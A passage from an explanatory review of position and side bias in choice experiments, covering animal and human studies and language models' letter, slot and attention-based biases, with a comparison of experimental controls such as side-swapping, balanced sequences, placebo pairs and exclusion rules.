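The researchers varied which side fed both rats from session to session and from rat to rat. Each session began with eight or ten trials in which only one door opened, so the chooser experienced both outcomes before its 15 free choices. A rat was then less likely to split its choices evenly just because it hadn't discovered the difference. The experimenter also moved around between trials so that a rat that wanted to approach or avoid a human would not keep turning the same way. Red light and a black curtain kept other landmarks out of sight.

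Each chooser also went through the same procedure with a toy rat as its partner, and pellets dropped into the toy's compartment just as they did for a real rat. A chooser that always went left should have done so with either partner, so a stable side bias could not explain a consistent difference between the two conditions.

With a real partner, the rats chose to feed both about 55% of the time, significantly more than half in each of the two batches. They made that choice less often with the toy. In the second batch, the rate with the toy was indistinguishable from half. In the first, it was significantly below half, perhaps because pellets the rats could see but not reach frustrated them. The researchers call this explanation speculative because the second batch did not repeat the effect.

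The average hid wide differences between rats. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues compared each rat's choices with the partner and with the toy, and classified 29 of the 48 as prosocial. The rats ranged from one that fed both 46% more often with the partner than with the toy to one that did so 15% less often.

Side bias can distort these individual scores more than the group average. The second batch first did seven sessions with each companion, which can't be divided evenly between two sides. Suppose the compartment that fed both rats was on the left in four of the seven sessions with the partner and in three with the toy. A rat that always went left would then choose that compartment 57% of the time with the partner and 43% with the toy, and would appear a third more generous towards the partner. These imbalances should mostly cancel out across 32 rats. Each rat in this batch also did three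 more sessions with each companion later, and the total of ten could be divided evenly.

The precautions prevent false signs of generosity better than they reveal generosity hidden by a side bias. The 19 rats the researchers classified as non-prosocial may have been indifferent to their partners, but some may have cared a little about the partner and more about going left. For two of the rats, the researchers plotted a running total that rises by one whenever the rat feeds both itself and its partner and falls by one whenever it feeds only itself. They shaded the sessions in which the compartment that fed both was on the left. The line would stay roughly level for an indifferent rat choosing at random, but would climb through every shaded session and fall through every unshaded one for a rat that always went left, even though both lines could end at the same height.

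## Why do animals, people and language models favour a position?

A rat that always turns left may do so because the left branch is darker, because its brain makes left turns easier, or because it once found food there. These causes look alike in a single session, but they lead to different behaviour in other sessions, mazes and animals. They also need different remedies. Moving a lamp helps if the light is the cause, but not if the rat would turn left in any maze.

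### Light, smell and access

Something in the apparatus or the room may make one side more attractive or easier to reach. A lamp may hang closer to one branch, an earlier animal may have left its smell there, or one door may open more easily. Every animal encounters the same lamp or door, so most should favour the same side.

The experimenter can find the cause of a side preference by moving the maze or its arms. If the cause is a smell in one arm, the animals should follow that arm when the experimenter moves it to the other side. If it is a lamp in the room, they should switch arms when the experimenter turns the whole maze to face the other way. An animal that tends to turn left will turn left in both cases.

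In *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans*, Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro (2020) let mice swim in a pool with three arms, each facing a screen. The arm with the correct pattern on its screen had two platforms, one on the left and one on the right, and the mouse could rest on either. Some mice favoured the left platform and others the right, so the bias probably didn't come mainly from a feature of the pool. The researchers also showed that a cue unrelated to the reward can easily create a shared bias. When the stripes on the screen drifted right, ten mice mostly chose the right platform, and when the stripes later drifted left, the preference switched.

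### Asymmetry in the brain and body

Many animals use the two halves of the brain for different things, which biologists call lateralization. Some fish, for instance, prefer to watch a predator with a particular eye. If lateralization causes a side bias, an animal should have the bias before any training and keep it in a new apparatus. Individuals may differ in which side they favour.

In *Does Brain Lateralization Affect the Performance in Binary Choice Tasks?*, Miletto Petrazzini, Pecunioso and colleagues (2020) gave 16 zebrafish two tests. In the first, each fish swam 20 times along a runway towards a dummy predator behind a barrier, exiting to the left or right each time. The researchers took the direction as a sign of which eye the fish preferred to use. In the second, a screen under the tank showed two coloured squares, and the fish got food if it swam over the correct colour, which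 appeared on the left or right at random.

Fish that turned right at the predator also tended to choose the square on the right, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The share of right-hand choices did not change significantly over 500 trials, so the bias was probably there from the start.

However, only five of the 16 fish chose the rewarded colour significantly more than half the time. In the other 11, colour did little to counteract a side bias, and the researchers accept that the correlation might not hold in a well-trained group. Both tests also record which way a fish turns, so a fish that finds it easier to swim to the right would give the same result whichever eye it prefers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fish already have a side bias when they enter the experiment than that the bias comes from watching predators with one eye.

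Mice also have strong side biases in mazes. Rogers and Bulman-Fleming (1998), in *Arousal mediates relations among medial paw preference, lateral paw preference*, tested mice 20 times each in a water-filled T-maze with an escape platform at the end of each branch. No mouse came close to splitting its turns evenly between left and right, and each mouse's first ten turns closely matched its last ten. The side a mouse favoured had no significant relation to the paw it used to reach straight ahead for food.

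Several experiments in rats have linked the direction of turning to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Rats tended to turn away from the half of the brain that had more dopamine, and electrically stimulating one half could reverse a rat's choice between two levers while the stimulation lasted. But Rogers and Bulman-Fleming also cite a study that compared four measures of left-right behaviour in the same rats. It found no consistent relation between these measures and dopamine, and a rat's direction on one measure did not predict its direction on another.

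A side bias may arise without a separate asymmetry. Miletto Petrazzini and colleagues cite computational work by Lebovich and others in which individual biases emerged from the neural circuits that make the decision. If that is right, some side bias is almost inevitable when choosing between two things.

### Reward, habit and forgetting

An animal that always goes left is right half the time, and that may be enough reward to keep it going left, especially if it hasn't worked out what the experimenter wants. A bias that arises this way should be weak at first, grow during training and shift when the rewards shift.

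For two days, Treviño and colleagues rewarded eight mice only for choosing the side they did not favour, to test whether reward can shift a side bias. The mice changed their choices, but soon returned to their old sides when this reward scheme ended. Rewarding alternation also produced it. In ordinary sessions, the last six or so trials influenced a mouse's next choice, and the last ten influenced a person's. Strongly biased subjects tended to repeat their last side, while weakly biased ones tended to switch.

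Mice that alternate because they are exploring, like those that ignored millet in the T-maze, need no reward for switching. If exploration is the cause, they should alternate less as the maze becomes familiar.

Individual biases can last a long time. Treviño's team tested 25 mice twice, 146 days apart, and a mouse's bias at the first test accounted for 96% of the variation at the second. For 14 people tested on consecutive days, the figure was 45%. The team could also identify individual mice from their records of left and right turns. Chance alone doesn't explain a bias this stable, but it could be either inborn or the result of an early habit.

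Some harbor seals' side biases changed during an experiment. In *Serial visual reversal learning in harbor seals (Phoca vitulina)*, Erdsack, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2022) taught four seals to choose between a vertical and a horizontal bar for food. Whenever a seal got at least 80% of a session right, the researchers switched which bar earned the food. One seal, Nick, chose the left in 76.2% of all trials. Another, Sam, chose the right in 71.1% of trials before the first switch, the left in 55.2% after it, and the right again in 66.5% after the second. The other two seals had no significant side bias at first and developed one for the left.

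Neither a fixed asymmetry in Sam's brain nor a fixed feature of the apparatus can explain why his favoured side reversed. Erdsack and colleagues suggest that Nick's bias was a response to forgetting. After many reversals, he may not have remembered at the start of a session which bar was currently correct, and gone left by default. This fits his first trials, where he chose left 87% of the time. It fits his later choices less well, because he could have worked out the rule for the whole session from the result of one trial. After the fifth reversal, he still went left at least 29 times in 30 in 15 of 26 sessions.

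Nick mastered 37 reversals, while none of the other three seals mastered more than two. He could therefore tell the bars apart despite his bias.

### Why easier choices don't always reduce the bias

If animals fall back on a side when they are unsure, making the options easier to tell apart should reduce the bias. Treviño and colleagues found that it did in one kind of task but not in another. They call a task "forced" when only one side is correct and "free" when both sides earn the same reward. The subject had to pick a side in both, so their "free" task is also a forced-choice test in the sense used here.

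In the human version, two images appeared side by side for a second, and the volunteer used a joystick to indicate where the target image had been. A correct answer led to a wait of 0.75 seconds and a wrong one to a wait of three. The volunteer then made a second choice between left and right. In the forced task, one side led to the shorter wait, but in the free task it didn't matter which side they chose. The mice similarly had to find the correct side in the forced task and could use either platform in the free one.

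The researchers varied how easy the images were to distinguish. In the forced task, going from no contrast to full contrast cut the mice's side bias by about 74%, and making the images less alike cut the volunteers' by about 60%. In the free task, easier images helped both species with the first choice but had no detectable effect on side bias in the second choice. Only eight mice and ten people did this version, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

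The difference makes sense because a side bias can reduce a subject's reward in the forced task but never in the free task, however clear the images are. When the images in the forced task are identical, nobody can do better than half, so going left every time works as well as anything else. As the images become clearer, a subject who ignores them loses more and more reward.

A preference test between two equally good drinks resembles the free task. Dyeing one drink blue would make the two easier to tell apart but give a mouse no more reason to leave its favoured side, whereas making one drink worse would give it more reason. This may be why a poorer item ended the side bias of three of the five people Bourret's team trained.

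### Reaching, reading and stopping early

With more than two options, people may favour the middle or the ends. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays*, tried to explain both with a few familiar psychological principles. In her essay *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019), she recalls that she first thought people generally preferred the middle. Then her student Eran Dayan studied menus, in a laboratory and in a real restaurant, and found a small but persistent advantage for the first and last items.

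Bar-Hillel explains position bias differently depending on how people go through the options. Someone who takes one of several identical cans from a shelf doesn't need to compare them, and the middle can is often the easiest to see and reach. But people have to read a menu one item after another, and they remember the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle, which makes them more likely to choose the first and last items.

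Position preferences also depend on whether someone else is involved. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, a summary of the review, people who need to coordinate with each other pick conspicuous places, such as the first position, while people who compete avoid them. Multiple-choice tests are competitive in this sense, because the writer hides the correct answer and the student looks for it. Attali and Bar-Hillel's *Guess Where* (2003) found that in single questions, writers and students both prefer the middle positions to the ends, by up to three or four to one.

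Rodway, Schepman and Thoma dispute part of this account in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* (2016). They point out that people also favour the middle of a row of pictures on paper or a screen, where reaching hardly matters. They reanalysed data from Li and Epley, who had asked people to choose one of three faces or paintings. When all three were attractive, 26 people chose the left one, 44 the middle and 27 the right. When all three were unattractive, 23 chose the left one, 28 the middle and 45 the right.

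Being easier to reach should help the middle item whether the items are good or bad. Rodway and colleagues think instead that people expect the best items to be in the middle, and that this expectation stops being useful when all the items are bad. Their account explains why the middle item lost its advantage, but it doesn't explain why the item on the right gained one.

People who read options in order can also stop early. A reader may take the first option that is good enough and never look at the rest, which economists call satisficing. If x and y are both good enough, she takes whichever comes first. Position should stop affecting her choice when only one of them is good enough, because she then takes that one wherever it appears. The stocking shoppers supposedly followed a different rule, switching to each new pair that was no worse than the last, which favours the end of the row.

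Satisficing need not be careless. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant treats a choice rule as a simple machine and measures its complexity by the number of internal states it needs. He proves that any rule simpler than always finding the best option can be affected by how the options are presented. The rules that best balance the quality of choices against complexity are forms of satisficing.

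Elections are a possible example. Meredith and Salant found that in Californian local elections, the candidate listed first won more often than expected and the candidate in the middle less often. The data were not enough to establish why, according to Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Salant's business school. If voters satisfice, a candidate's chance of winning should fall steadily down the list, while if they remember both ends better, it should rise again at the bottom. In a test with only two options, both are ends, so an advantage for the ends doesn't help predict which will win.

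### Letters and slots in a prompt

An option in a prompt usually has a label, such as "A", and a slot, such as first or last. A model may favour a particular label or a particular slot, regardless of the other. It may also use text in some parts of a long prompt more than in others, which can affect its choices even if it favours no label or slot.

*PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. The system answered "D" to 22 of 50 questions, although the correct letters were probably spread almost evenly. D was always the last option, so the system may have favoured either the letter or the last position. Rearranging the answer texts doesn't show which if D stays last. The experimenter also has to change the order of the letters, as in the last two rows of this table.

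| What the model reads | Choice if it always favours "A" | Choice if it always favours the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| A: x, then B: y | x | x |
| A: y, then B: x | y | y |
| B: x, then A: y | y | x |
| B: y, then A: x | x | y |

A language model's bias towards an answer letter could come directly from its training text. The model learns to predict what comes next, and when it has to answer with a letter, it gives each letter a probability. If "A" is more common than "D" in the training text, "A" may start with a higher probability. This won't matter if one answer is clearly right, but it can decide the choice when the options are otherwise about equally likely.

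*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this explanation but doesn't test it. The paper reports that some models avoided D when the correct answer was moved to each of the four positions in turn. They may have avoided it because the letter is rare or because it was the last option, and the paper acknowledges that its test can't separate the two. Letter frequency can't explain why the *PageRecall* system chose D so often, although that result comes from a small sample of 50 questions.

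*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) provides better evidence that slots matter on their own. Models wrote multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded where the models put the correct answer. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answer moved towards the first position. The models therefore favoured a slot even without a label, and the letters had weakened that tendency. However, writing a question is a different task from choosing an answer, so a model may not have the same bias in both.

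Models could learn from human writing to favour a position. If test writers put correct answers in the middle, a model trained on their questions might learn to expect them there. Published exams are probably a weak source of this bias, because Attali and Bar-Hillel found that deliberately balancing the answer key removes nearly all of the middle bias.

Later training may also add a position bias. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. If the reward model scores one position too highly, the language model could pick up the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) identified patterns in the internal activity of reward models that track whether the selected answer is A, B, C or D, and then removed them. In one model, called DeBERTa, accuracy on a set of maths questions had depended heavily on the position of the correct answer.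 Removing the patterns reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In another model, based on Llama, the standard deviation barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

### How attention favours the ends of a text

Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models use information best when it is near the beginning or end of a long prompt. Models use information in between less well, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". This is partly due to the transformer, the design behind most language models.

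A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) takes in information from other tokens, and a mechanism called attention sets how much it takes from each. Most language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses causal attention as a network of one-way links and traces information from layer to layer.

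The effect appears even in a text of three tokens. Suppose each token gives equal weight to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token contains a third of each. The second token now also contains some of the first, and in the next layer the last token draws on both. The first token's information therefore reaches the last token by more routes than the last token's own information, which has only one.

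Transformers also have residual connections, which keep a token's existing content and add new information to it. The bottom row of the table shows the result if each token keeps half of its old content in every layer and takes the other half from attention.

| What the last token contains | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer of attention | 33% | 33% | 33% |
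| After two layers of attention | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After two layers, with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Causal attention favours the beginning of a text, and residual connections favour the end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) works out the same kind of averaging for long texts and many layers. In this idealised model, the influence of the middle shrinks in proportion to 1/(H − 1)!, where H is the number of layers, so with ten layers the factor is 1/362,880. The pattern exists before training, and the paper's comparison of untrained and trained networks indicates that ordinary training does not remove it.

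Real models do not spread attention equally across tokens, and other parts of their design also affect it. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) describes how common forms of position encoding, which represents how far apart tokens are, increase attention to recent text. The first few tokens also receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, and Xiao and colleagues (2024) called them "attention sinks". *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines causal attention, residual connections and position encoding. Across 30 pairings of models and datasets, its predictions of how much each token influenced the model were about 85% closer to the measurements than the predictions of two simpler versions.

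Training can still change which position a model favours. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares copies of the same passage-search model trained on examples in which the useful information was always near the beginning, always near the end, or evenly spread. When the information was at the start of a passage, the copy trained on beginnings scored 0.672 on a measure of search quality and the copy trained on endings scored 0.415. When it was far into a long passage, they scored 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. Scores varied less with position after training on evenly spread examples. A model's design may therefore give it an initial bias, which the training data can strengthen, weaken or reverse.

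These experiments measure how well models find or use information, not which of two options they choose. If the same mechanisms affect preference tests, they should matter more when each option is a long document than when it is a single line, because short options are close together in the prompt. Changing the option letters should make no difference to this effect. Causal attention also treats the two options differently at any length, because the model can use the first option when processing the second, but processes the first without seeing the second. This could favour either option, depending on how the model has learned to use the comparison.

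## Which experimental controls work, and what does each miss?

Experimenters can arrange a test so that a position effect favours neither option. This works even if nobody knows what causes the effect, but it doesn't remove a subject's habit of choosing one side. Experimenters can also try to break the habit or exclude the subjects that have it, but they then have to distinguish the habit from a preference before the test has measured either.

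### Swapping the sides

Powell and Schlupp (2024), in *No geographical differences in male mate choice in a widespread fish*, tested whether males of *Limia perugiae*, a small fish from Hispaniola, prefer larger females. They put a large female at one end of a tank and a small female at the other, each in a transparent, perforated cylinder so that the male could see and smell both. After ten minutes to settle, the male swam freely for five minutes while the researchers timed how long he spent near each female. They then returned him to the middle, swapped the females and repeated the procedure.

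The swap reveals a side bias because a male following a female changes ends when she does, while a male with a constant side bias stays at the same end.

A single swap doesn't protect against a bias that changes during the test. If a male starts on the left and drifts to the right as he gets used to the tank, he will seem to follow whichever female started on the left. Because the large female could start at either end, a drift shared by all the males should largely cancel out across the group. It would still distort each male's score.

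Swapping the options' positions on every trial can make a habit of switching sides look like a preference. In *Microbial Protein as a novel ingredient in pet food*, dogs and cats chose between two bowls at four meals over two days, and the bowls changed places at every meal. An animal that switched sides at every meal would have gone to the same food all four times. If the new food had instead been on the left, right, right and left, the same animal would have gone to each food twice.

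When subjects choose only once, experimenters counterbalance across subjects by putting x on the left for half of them and on the right for the rest. If a draught sends all eight animals in a group to the left, four choose x and four choose y. But each animal has seen x on only one side, so its choice is weak evidence of what it likes.

Counterbalancing across subjects also fails in the earlier example, where eight animals each choose ten times and always go to their own favourite side. Wherever x is placed, each animal is equally likely to favour that side or the other, so pooling the 80 choices still gives a false-positive rate of 73%. Swapping sides so that x is on each side for half of each animal's trials fixes this, because every animal then chooses x exactly five times.

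### Random sequences with extra rules

Tossing a coin to decide where x goes on each trial avoids a regular schedule, but short random sequences are often lopsided. In ten tosses, x lands on each side exactly five times in only about a quarter of cases. It lands on the left at least seven times in about 17% of cases, and a subject that always goes left will then choose x at least 70% of the time.

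In 1933, L. W. Gellermann proposed five rules for rejecting unsuitable sequences. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023), in *PyGellermann*, extend the rules to other lengths and provide software that generates random sequences until one passes. For ten trials, the rules are:

| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| x is on each side five times | Always choosing one side |
| x is on the same side at most three times in a row | Learning to favour a side during a long run |
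| Each half of the sequence has x on each side at least twice | Changing the favoured side halfway through |
| x changes sides at most five times | Switching sides after every trial |
| Alternating singly or in pairs finds x about half the time | Alternating in step with the sequence |

The sequence left, right, right, right, left, right, left, left, left, right passes the first four rules. It fails the last one, because a subject that alternates sides, starting on the left, would find x eight times out of ten.

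These rules make the sequence more predictable. After three trials with x on the left, x must be on the right in the next trial, and a subject could learn this. Jadoul and colleagues also warn that a subject that repeats rewarded choices and switches after unrewarded ones may get longer runs of rewards, which could strengthen the habit. They see no consensus on a better method, and note that the rules matter less in long sessions, where random sequences tend to be balanced.

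Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, found that restricting the sequence of rewarded sides can even increase side bias. They simulated a chooser that ignored the options and remembered only which side had recently given a reward. They tested it on fully random sequences and on sequences where the reward never appeared on the same side more than three times in a row. With the restricted sequences, the chooser made more runs of choices to one side under most of the settings they tried.

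The model's equations suggest that this happens because banning long runs makes alternation more common. If the chooser has just found a reward on the left, and the reward then moves right and back, the chooser can stay on the left, miss once and get another reward before its memory of the last one fades. A long run of rewards on the right would have broken this habit. The simulation used only the three-in-a-row rule and a chooser that ignored the options, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how often real animals have it.

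Balancing the sides also doesn't help if the rewards teach the subject what to choose. In *Developing a Preference Scale for a Bear*, a bear called Migwan chose between pictures of two foods, one her carers thought she liked and one they thought she liked least. The less-liked food never appeared on the same side more than three times in a row. But Migwan got a reward only for choosing a food she supposedly liked, so she could have learned which pictures earned a reward without preferring the foods in them.

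### Testing the empty apparatus

An experimenter can also check for side bias before introducing the options, as in the lights-off test in *Light wavelength and pulsing frequency affect avoidance responses of Canada geese*. The researchers' model of the birds' choices had an intercept of −0.36 (SE = 0.26, p = 0.158), and they concluded that the arena had no side bias.

The intercept is the natural logarithm of the odds of going right. Since e^−0.36 is about 0.70, the geese went right about 7 times for every 10 times they went left, so the chance of going right was 7/17, or about 41%. The 95% range for the intercept is −0.36 ± 1.96 × 0.26, or −0.87 to 0.15, which corresponds to a chance of going right between about 30% and 54%.

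The 95% range is wide because the 23 geese made at most three choices each, or 69 in all. If the geese went right 40% of the time, a test of 69 independent choices would detect this bias only about one time in three. The researchers would need roughly 200 choices for an 80% chance of detecting it. A stronger test would set an acceptable range in advance, such as 40% to 60%, and require the whole 95% range to fall inside it, but the 95% range here extends beyond those limits.

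Opposite biases in individual birds can also cancel out in the average, as they can with mice in a conditioning box. Three trials are too few to classify a single goose, because a goose with no bias has a one in four chance of going the same way every time. If none of the 23 geese were biased, about six would do so by chance. If 15 did, that would be good evidence that some birds had a side bias, but it wouldn't show which ones.

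In the main experiment, each goose was due to see red and blue lights, both steady and pulsing, on each side of the arena. The researchers randomised the sides for the first four trials and reversed them for the last four. The light's side was still related to its colour and the trial number, so they left side out of their later models. Sides were balanced for a goose that completed all eight trials, but on any one trial, the red light could be on the left for more geese than on the right.

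The geese at first tended to avoid the red light and later approached it. If they tended to choose the left side, which the pretest didn't rule out, the red light's position could explain some of that change. Four of the 23 birds also didn't complete all eight trials, which made the design less balanced.

Testing with an empty apparatus can reveal faults in the apparatus, such as hiding places, but not a bias that develops later, like those that two of the harbor seals developed during training. Christensen, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Shuttle-box systems for studying preferred environmental ranges by aquatic animals*, describe tanks with two connected chambers whose water differs in temperature or another property. Animals may hide in the corners, in a long passage between the chambers or in a middle chamber. A fish that hides in a corner can seem to prefer the temperature there.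 Round chambers and a short passage remove some of these hiding places.

### Offering the same thing twice

In food tasting, researchers call two identical samples a placebo pair. If people report a preference between them, something other than the food must have produced it. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave consumers placebo pairs of potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies. Most reported a preference, even though the paired test included a "no preference" option. They reported slightly fewer preferences when they rated how much they liked each sample instead of comparing the two.

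Some of these preferences may have been real, since two cookies from the same packet are never exactly alike. Others may have arisen because participants felt they ought to have an opinion. That feeling alone would not create a position effect, because people could pick at random. Researchers therefore also have to record which sample each person chose.

*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using the answers to a placebo pair, which consists of two identical samples, as a baseline. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues) presents statistical tests for comparing the answers to a real pair with that baseline. Suppose 40% of people say they prefer the first of two identical samples, 20% the second and 40% neither. If a real pair with x first gets the same percentages, twice as many people choose x as y, but the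 result is no evidence that people prefer x.

The baseline test with identical samples can also overstate the position effect in the real test. People who choose by position when they have no difference to go on may choose by taste when the samples differ. An experimenter who then subtracts the whole baseline effect will correct for more bias than there was.

### Making the subject try both options

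A child who always takes the picture on the left may never learn what the one on the right leads to. The experimenter can prevent this by having the child try both before the choices begin. In *Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training*, coloured cards stood for two treatments for challenging behaviour. The participants first experienced what each card led to, equally often for both, and then made ten choices between the cards, which lay at equal distances from them.

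Forced visits may also weaken the side bias itself. Behaviorist Book Club's *Eliminating biased selections during concurrent‐chains schedules*, a summary of research by Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), reports that three to five forced exposures removed position bias in seven minimally verbal autistic children. The children picked a picture and received the item after a short task, so they may not have known at first what each picture led to. Forced visits are less likely to help if a subject already knows what is on both sides and still prefers one side, or has a habit that this knowledge doesn't affect.

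A forced visit can also influence the next choice. A mouse that explores by alternating will tend to go right after a forced visit to the left, so the experimenter has to balance the side of the last visit. *Further validation of the affective bias test* describes a way to put more time between the visits and the choice. Over four days, rats learned to find food in two digging materials, one after a treatment such as a drug and the other without it, always on separate days. On the fifth day, they chose between the two. The researchers counterbalanced the positions of the bowls and the materials, because a rat might prefer digging in one material. This test depends more on memory, so an even split could also mean that the rats had forgotten the difference.

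### Correcting the habit

Kangas and Branch note in *Empirical validation of a procedure to correct position and stimulus biases* that occasional rewards can maintain a side bias in pigeons learning to choose the option that matches a sample. Correction procedures, such as the repeated trials that Bourret and colleagues used, make the bias less rewarding.

Repeating trials after errors also changes the score expected by chance. In *History-based action selection bias in posterior parietal cortex*, mice saw stripes drifting forward or downward and had to make the matching choice. After an error, the next trial showed the same stripes, and after three rewarded trials with one direction, the direction changed. Under these rules, a mouse that ignores the stripes but favours one response will score below 50%, because it keeps getting the trials it is likely to get wrong.

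The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the repetition rule alone. If the mouse makes its favourite response with chance p, it needs on average 1/p trials to get past a stimulus that requires that response and 1/(1 − p) trials to get past the other. It makes one correct choice each time, so its accuracy is:

2 / (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p)

A mouse that ignores the stripes scores 50% if it has no bias, but 32% if it makes the same response 80% of the time. If a mouse with that bias scored 45%, it would be using the stripes, but an experimenter who assumed a chance level of 50% would conclude that it wasn't. The researchers therefore estimated each session's constant bias and calculated the chance level from it.

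The subject might also learn the correction rule instead of the task. The mice did only slightly better on trials set by the rules than on random ones, so they made little use of the pattern. *The Head-fixed Behaving Rat* still recommends correcting biases during training but not during the final measurement, because past rewards and responses give clues about the next trial.

Another method is to move the correct answer away from the favoured position. In *Establishing initial auditory‐visual conditional discriminations and emergence of initial tacts*, a boy called Colton always picked the middle picture. After he wrongly chose the middle three times in a row, his therapist stopped putting the correct picture there until he had earned rewards for three correct answers elsewhere. With this method, a child may learn to avoid the middle rather than to look at the pictures.

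All of these procedures need a known correct answer, so an experimenter can use them only before the preference test, not during it.

### Leaving out biased subjects

Powell and Schlupp decided in advance to exclude any male that spent more than 80% of his time on one side of the tank, because they couldn't be sure that his times reflected mate choice. They excluded 20 fish (19.4%), ranging from 0 of 10 in one population to 6 of 15 in another.

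Excluding males that spend more than 80% of their time on one side of the tank can only remove those with no preference or a moderate one. If we ignore time spent in the middle, such a male spent over 60% of each period on that side, even when the female he liked less was there, so he can't have spent more than 70% of his time with either female. A male with a strong preference for large females follows them and stays in the study, while one with the same side bias but a weaker preference may be excluded.

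Exclusion can therefore make a group's preference look stronger than it is. Imagine 100 males, of which 60 spend 90% of their time with the large female, wherever she is, and 40 spend 90% of their time on the left. On average, the 100 males spend 74% of their time with the large female. After the experimenter excludes the 40 that favour the left, the average rises to 90%.

Excluding fish probably had little effect on the average in the real experiment. Powell and Schlupp give an average preference of 0.884, which appears to be on a transformed scale and corresponds to about 60% of the time that males spent near either female. If the 20 excluded fish had split their time evenly, including them would have lowered the average to about 58%. Exclusion could matter more for the comparison between populations, because it removed 40% of the males from one population and none from another. Powell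 and Schlupp found no significant difference between the populations, but they compared only the males that remained.

Researchers who use a short test may also wrongly exclude subjects with no side bias. An unbiased animal has a 22% chance of choosing the same side at least five times out of six, but only a 2% chance of choosing the same side at least nine times out of ten. *Antioxidant Treatment with N-acetyl Cysteine* defined a mouse's "turn bias" as the direction it chose at least four times out of seven. Because seven choices can't divide evenly, every mouse had a turn bias. This was fine for the experiment, where the researchers only needed a direction to train each mouse against, but the rule would be useless for deciding which mice to exclude.

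Food researchers can similarly exclude people who report a preference between identical samples, as Sung and colleagues describe. Most of the consumers in the study by Kim and colleagues reported such a preference, so this rule could remove more than half of a panel. The people who remain may also be more willing than others to report no preference, even when two products differ.

Researchers can show how much their exclusions matter by reporting the result both with and without the excluded subjects.

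### Labels and slots in a prompt

Many of these controls have equivalents for language models. Swapping two options in a prompt corresponds to swapping sides, and asking each question in a separate conversation prevents the model from alternating between answers. The experimenter can also change the order of the letters, or use labels with no natural order, to separate a bias towards a letter from a bias towards a position.

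In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project had models choose the better of two responses. Replacing the usual labels with abstract ones such as "ID_123" reduced position bias by 4 to 7 percentage points, but a noticeable bias often remained.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on academic multiple-choice questions and measured how far its answers were from an even spread over the positions, where zero is perfectly even. Removing the option labels reduced the figure from 0.0191 to 0.0101, shuffling the options reduced it to 0.0033, and doing both reduced it to 0.0018. But shuffling also spreads the correct answers more evenly, so a model that knows many of them will spread its choices more evenly even if its position bias hasn't changed.

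The model's accuracy was 68% at first, 67% with the labels removed, 65% with the options shuffled, and only 24% with both changes. Jeong and colleagues concluded that the model had depended on shortcuts, but that is hard to reconcile with the small drops from either change alone. An error in matching unlabelled answers to the shuffled options could also explain the 24% score, which is no better than guessing.

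### Placing answers against the bias

Jeong and colleagues propose a further control called SCOPE. They first ask a model thousands of times to choose between meaningless strings of letters, to measure how often it picks each slot when the content gives it no reason to prefer one. They then remove the labels and put the correct answer more often in the slots the model picks less, with probability proportional to 1/p for a slot it picks with probability p. SCOPE also tends to put the most similar wrong answer far from the correct one.

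If a model picks the first of two slots 80% of the time, SCOPE puts the correct answer there only 20% of the time. A model that guesses by position is then right in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, the same rate as the biased mouse whose errors were repeated. If the correct answer were in each slot equally often, the model would be right half the time, however strong its bias. Equal placement is therefore enough to stop position from raising the average score, while SCOPE lowers a biased guesser's score below chance.

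This makes it unsuitable for preference tests. If the model were indifferent between x and y, and the experimenter treated x as the "correct" answer, the model would choose x 32% of the time and appear to prefer y. The meaningless strings also share the weakness of a placebo pair, since a model may rely more on position when it has no other basis for choosing.

Jeong and colleagues asked each question five times in their main experiment. With SCOPE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for consistently choosing correct answers rose from 0.85 to 0.91 out of 1, but the number of questions it got wrong all five times also rose, from 34 to 59. The prompt was the same each time, so a model that always picked one slot would also have been consistent. Consistency here is therefore weak evidence that the model was responding to the content.

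### Asking for unbiased choices

Telling the subject to ignore position can increase the bias. When Padolsey added an instruction to avoid position bias to prompts with the labels "(A)" and "(B)", the models' tendency to favour the second option rose by more than five percentage points. The effect varied with the labels. One set-up had been more balanced before the instruction, but afterwards the models chose A only 26.6% of the time.

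Jeong and colleagues also tested an instruction against selection bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for consistently correct answers fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The drop is another sign that such instructions can do harm, though it doesn't show that the model's position bias grew, since the instruction could have made its answers less consistent in other ways.

A model may not be able to tell which option its bias favours, so telling it to correct for the bias could make it overcorrect or become more biased. People may have a similar problem. Nearly all the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study denied that position could have affected their choice, so they probably wouldn't have thought there was anything to correct.

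### The controls compared

| Control | What it removes or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
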